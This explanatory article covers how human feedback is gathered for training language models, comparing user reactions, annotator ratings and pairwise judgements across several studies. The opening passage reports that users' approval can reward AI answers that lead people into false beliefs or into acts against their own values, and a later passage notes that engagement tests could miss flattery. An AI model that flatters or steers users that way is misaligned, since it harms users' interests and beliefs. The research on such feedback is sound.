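Approval also depended on whether users noticed the harm. It was above average in conversations where people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the AI's advice or judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values. Users often expressed regret in the latter conversations. Training on ratings given before the consequences appear can therefore reward answers that users later regret.

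The comparison does not prove that the harmful content caused the approval, because users chose whether to rate, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit problematic behaviour, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices did not substantially change the rate of problematic responses. The preference model therefore lacked the strong tilt found in users' ratings, but would not reliably correct it.

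### Correcting for silence

A developer who knows how likely pleased and displeased users are to respond can remove the bias by dividing each group's number of ratings by its response probability. For the dry answer in the earlier table, 8 thumbs up divided by 0.01 gives 800 pleased users, and 4 thumbs down divided by 0.02 gives 200 displeased users, so the corrected approval rate is 80%. But these probabilities are hard to estimate because they depend on whether users are pleased, which the developer can't see for users who don't respond.

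Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, estimate both quantities together. Their method, ImplicitRM, applies to signals that are only ever positive, such as copying an answer. It assumes that a copy requires a pleased user who also acts on it. If q is the estimated chance that the user is pleased and p the chance that they act, the chance that a silent user is pleased is

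q(1 − p) / (1 − qp)

Let q be the probability that a user is pleased with an answer, and p the probability that a pleased user copies it, assuming that displeased users never do. If q = 0.6 and p = 0.04, the probability that a user who didn't copy the answer was pleased is 59%, barely below the initial 60%. If p = 0.9, it is 13%, because a pleased user would probably have copied the answer. ImplicitRM uses these probabilities instead of zeros as soft labels for answers that weren't copied, and updates its estimates of q and p during training.

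The researchers simulated copying by hiding labels in three existing datasets. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a model trained with silence counted as dislike. Simple weighting by response probability explained only 6%, 15% and 59%, because silence still counted as dislike. Policies trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also scored higher on safety tests than policies trained with the simpler rewards.

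The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of who is pleased and who acts are correct. Data on copying cannot guarantee this alone, because a copy rate of 2.4% could mean that 60% of users are pleased and 4% of those copy, or that 30% are pleased and 8% of those copy. The simulations tested cases in which 10% to 90% of pleased users acted, but real reactions can be far rarer, as Meta's 0.1% rate shows.

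### Checking user ratings against trained annotators

Meta used reactions more cautiously in a later project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from comparisons by trained annotators. The developers also trained classifiers to predict user signals, including thumbs up, thumbs down and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but used only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, and only to help select responses for supervised training. They found that user signals were still noisy after extensive filtering, and they consider the use of these signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

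Comparing results on different sets of conversations gave an early warning of over-optimisation. The reward model preferred the twelfth version's responses to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on real users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign. However, their live tests measure engagement, so the tests could miss flattery that keeps people talking.

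Expert checks also need reliable labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of responses. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against one annotator's choice per pair, and from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. A developer who checked only against single annotators' choices could therefore conclude that training had hardly worked.

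Users' written replies can provide more information than a thumbs up, because they often explain what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models directly on these replies, without ratings or a reward model, and reports better instruction-following on standard benchmarks.

AI judges may fail to recognise this kind of improvement. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise faulty answers with and without users' feedback. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 26% to 53% for a small model and from 70% to 89% for a larger one. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision in 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for the larger one.

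An AI judge also decided which problems counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real conversations. It agreed with them much more on answers with deliberately inserted errors, but even there it preferred the larger model's corrected answer in only 54.6% of cases. Developers who rely on an AI judge to check user feedback could therefore reject feedback that made answers more accurate.

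## Single ratings compared with pairwise judgements

A chatbot user normally sees one answer, so a reaction to that answer may be the only judgement a company can get. A developer who pays annotators can ask them either to rate each output or to choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt.

### The case for each format

Pairwise comparisons do not require people to share a rating scale. A person's leniency raises their opinion of both outputs equally, so it does not affect which one they prefer. Ratings have the same advantage if one person rates both outputs and the developer uses only the difference between the two scores.

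Comparisons may also be easier. A reader can prefer one poem to another without deciding what separates a 3 from a 4.

Ratings record more about each output than pairwise judgements do. A comparison gives "A is better" whether A and B would score 5 and 1 or 4 and 3. A rater can give two bad outputs a 1 each, but someone comparing them has to choose one unless the developer offers another option. A rating also needs only one output, while a comparison needs two. Ten outputs take ten ratings but form 45 pairs, although a developer can often get a good ranking from a fraction of the pairs.

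### Which format people agree on more

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both singly and in pairs. The study used paintings rather than model outputs, but few other studies isolate the effect of the format so well. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three genres, scored paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as composition. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs per genre on the same qualities and could call a tie.

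| Measure of agreement | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W (similarity of the experts' rankings, at most 1) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, pair by pair | 0.373 | 0.309 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |

For the last two rows, the researchers turned ratings into comparisons by checking which painting in each pair had the higher score. These rows are the fairer test because an expert's ranking from comparisons draws on about 24 judgements of each painting, which averages out mistakes, while a ranking from ratings uses only one. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when both formats had the same number of judgements. However, the experts always rated first, so they knew the paintings better when they compared them.

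The ratings also show that a shared scale is hard to achieve. The experts could look at reference paintings for the score levels at any time, yet their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the extreme scores of 1 and 5 in 10% of judgements, and another did so in 81%.

The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7. Experts took roughly 42 seconds to judge a pair and 34 to rate a single painting, so most of the extra time came from the number of pairs.

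Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no such advantage for chatbot responses. They had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of responses from a public dataset. Each annotator rated responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses and said how large the difference was. Two people judged each item. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the graded comparisons. When the researchers reduced both to a choice of A, B or neither, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40. The laboratory study of translations also found almost equal agreement in the two formats before the researchers removed any raters.

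The results may differ because the painting experts had detailed criteria for each quality, while the students had to decide for themselves what "quality" meant. The judging task also affects agreement. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports higher agreement when annotators mark errors in two translations side by side than in one at a time.

People are not fully consistent in pairwise judgements either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, but 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. People also disagree with one another about close pairs. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), agreement among five annotators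 had an alpha of 0.47, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and another chose a winner.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

People can agree with one another because they all respond to something superficial, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether judgements matched a known order of quality. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal documents of excellent, good or intermediate quality for 30 tasks, and 51 lawyers judged the results. When the lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents singly, the one intended to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes for a single score.

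In this study, lawyers produced each single score by awarding and deducting points on a detailed checklist. In about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, documents of different quality earned the same points. A single rating based on overall impression might have separated the documents better, and would have been faster.

Length explains much of the comparisons' success. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker document in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, the lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more. Rewriting may also have changed the documents in other ways. The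 lawyers did not score the lengthened documents on the checklist, so the experiment does not show whether single scores would have been less affected by length.

Some evidence from AI judges suggests that single ratings are less swayed by style than pairwise judgements. Jeong, Park and colleagues found in *The Comparative Trap* that language models preferred wordy, authoritative answers more strongly when they compared two answers than when they scored each alone. Placing outputs side by side makes differences easy to see, including those that have little to do with quality.

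### When a rating and a comparison disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons favour the same response in a pair. People rated responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model, on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers treated the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one, and separately collected pairwise comparisons in which annotators could answer "equal".

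| Verdicts on 500 pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| Equal ratings, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Unequal ratings, but the comparison was a tie | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Human ratings and pairwise judgements disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, and those from GPT-3.5 Turbo disagreed on 58%. Most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format but not the other. Ties are common with ratings partly because people gave many responses the maximum score of 7.

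The 59.4% overstates the effect of the format, because people also disagree when they use the same format. When measuring agreement on comparisons, Bansal and colleagues counted half an agreement if one person declared a tie and another made a choice. By this rule, one person agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. Ratings therefore matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched the majority's.

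Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each annotator's ratings with the same person's pairwise judgements. The two agreed on 60% of pairs and favoured opposite responses on 12%. Some of the disagreement is random variation, but the format can also change what people pay attention to. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, annotators comparing two responses preferred the dense one because the other was dull. Annotators rating the responses singly penalised the dense one for not following the instructions.

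#### The winner depends on the test

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B, which they did not fine-tune, generated 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca-7B's win rate.

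| How people judged the responses | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Ratings | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Each reward model beat the other when people judged in the format it had learned from. The comparison-trained model's 5.9-point lead in pairwise judgements (first row) is substantial, but the rating-trained model's 0.7-point lead in single ratings (second row) is small enough to be chance. Developers should still be wary of evaluating a model only in the format used for training.

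This test could not show the main advantage of ratings, which is that they record how much better one response is than another. Picking the best of 64 responses depends only on their order, whereas fine-tuning with a KL penalty also uses the size of the differences.

### Reward models trained on the same responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) added comparisons to their existing HelpSteer2 ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. For each prompt, three to five annotators first rated both responses from 0 to 4 on the five attributes, then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not call a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. They also wrote a justification for each choice.

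The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. They dropped 10% of the pairs because the judgements still differed too much, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after these steps, compared with 0.791 for the filtered helpfulness ratings. The researchers removed near-ties only from the comparisons, so the higher figure does not show that comparisons are more reliable.

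Preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings, partly because the same people gave both, one straight after the other. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons can reveal differences that a five-point scale does not capture. But under the guidelines, annotators were to choose the shorter response when everything else was equal, so some of these preferences may only reflect that rule.

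Wang and colleagues trained regression models on the ratings and Bradley-Terry models on the comparisons, all starting from Llama 3.1 70B. With r₊ and r₋ as the rewards of the better and worse response, and m as the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, they tried three losses for the comparisons:

regular: −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

margin: −log σ(r₊ − r₋ − m)

scaled: −m log σ(r₊ − r₋)

The margin version pushes the two rewards further apart when the preference is strong. The scaled version weights a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one, but doesn't set how far apart the rewards should be.

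| Training data | Method | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings | Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Both | Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| Both | The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

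The best model from each format scored almost the same on RewardBench. The benchmark has 2,985 items, so a difference of 0.3 points means little. It also tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, which is what Bradley-Terry models learn to do, so the regression model did well to match them. Among the models trained only on comparisons, using the strength of each preference helped with the scaled loss but not with the margin loss.

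The best result came from training on ratings first and comparisons second. The last row adds a technique called ExPO, which pushes the model's weights further in the direction the second stage moved them. Training in this order did not always help, since regular Bradley-Terry training after the helpfulness regression scored 92.7, slightly below the regression alone. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also tried converting the ratings into comparisons, but this worked less well than collecting comparisons directly.

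Using the 94.1 model as the reward for REINFORCE raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on Arena Hard from 55.7% to 85.0%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The reward model was trained on both single ratings and pairwise judgements, so this result does not show how much each contributed to the gain.

### Why comparisons cannot settle every trade-off

Accuracy on pairs does not measure how much an improvement on one prompt is worth compared with an improvement on another, which matters in fine-tuning. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that comparisons alone cannot always determine this.

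Suppose training can produce only two models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but they value the improvements differently.

| | Value of the better medical answer | Value of the better poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 5 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Developer Q | 1 | 5 | Model 2 |

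Both developers would make the same choice in every comparison, so they would collect identical datasets. An algorithm that learns only from the dataset must return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the datasets remain identical.

The problem disappears if training can produce a model that gives both the better answer and the better poem. In practice, training often improves some outputs and makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

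The proof also treats each comparison as certain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better output more consistently when the difference in reward is larger, so repeated comparisons would reveal how strong a preference is. The guarantees that Ji and colleagues proved for comparisons rely on this assumption. Whitfill and Slocum object that consistency measures how obvious a difference is, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone would choose a text without a glaring spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally valuable. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which can't show how consistently people choose.

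Ratings can be used to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another only if a one-point gain is worth the same on every prompt. Ordinary ratings may not meet this condition. A rater might give two answers to a medical question a 5 and a 2, and give two poems written for another prompt the same scores, because each score describes quality by the standards of its own prompt. The difference in ratings would then be equal, even if the error in the worse medical answer could seriously harm someone.

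### Pricing the difference between two outputs

Whitfill and Slocum reject basic five-point scales for this purpose because an output rated 1 is not necessarily one-fifth as good as one rated 5. They use money instead, since five dollars is worth five times as much as one. But their method needs only equal steps between ratings, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt never changes which model is best. Their objection to star ratings therefore holds only if the steps between stars are unequal.

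Because only differences matter, annotators compare two responses instead of pricing each one separately. They state how much they would pay to replace one with the other, so this is still a pairwise judgement, with a number added. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements of chatbot responses. The researchers divided each annotator's prices by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. No money changed hands, and people may state prices they would not actually pay.

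The researchers replaced DPO's loss with the squared difference between the price and the gap in rewards implied by the policy. This loss has the same form as the earlier one for rating gaps, with prices in place of those gaps. They call the method cardinal DPO (CDPO).

In the most direct test, labellers judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. They compared and priced the individual responses, then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16, with both counted as right if the labeller had no overall preference. The prices evidently contained useful information about importance. But the same people gave the prices and the overall verdicts, so some may have reached their verdict by adding up their own prices.

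Results from ordinary fine-tuning were weaker. The researchers trained versions of Mistral 7B on the real prices with CDPO and on the corresponding choices with DPO. On held-out pairs, the CDPO model favoured the better response 51.6% of the time and the DPO model 51.1%, both barely above chance. Weighting the pairs by price raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, DPO did better, with 66.7% to CDPO's 55.6%. On Arena Hard, CDPO won 5.9% of contests against GPT-4 and DPO won 3.8%.

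The benefit was larger in a simulation where an existing reward model supplied exact reward differences, with CDPO achieving a 50% higher average reward than DPO. Human prices are much noisier than these differences. The experiments give good reason to record the strength of a preference, but they did not compare prices with ratings of single outputs.

### Choosing a format

Ratings are the natural choice when each user has seen only one output. They are also better when a developer needs an absolute standard, for example to select good responses for supervised training. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2 predicts scores on the original scale from 0 to 4, so the developer can keep every response above 3. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' combined model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same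 prompt.

Pairwise comparisons are better when the developer only needs to rank outputs for the same prompt, especially if the outputs are too similar for a coarse scale to separate. They also suit projects where each annotator judges only a few outputs, because the developer can't reliably estimate that person's leniency. If the outputs differ greatly in length, the developer should check that annotators aren't choosing outputs just because they are longer.

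When training has to trade off quality on one prompt against quality on another, the developer needs to know how strong each preference is. If annotators are already comparing two outputs, asking how strongly they prefer one adds little work. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers estimated that putting a price on their preference made each judgement take 6% to 10% longer.

With a larger budget, a developer can use comparisons to rank outputs and ratings to set their absolute level. The warmPref-PS algorithm similarly learns from archived comparisons before collecting ratings. Zhao and colleagues chose a few paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on, fixed them near scores of 2, 3 and 4, and used comparisons to place the others around them. With these anchors, two formulas for turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with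 0.28 without them. The researchers needed only three to six anchors for each group of 50 paintings, so a developer who already has comparisons may need relatively few reliable ratings to give them an absolute scale.
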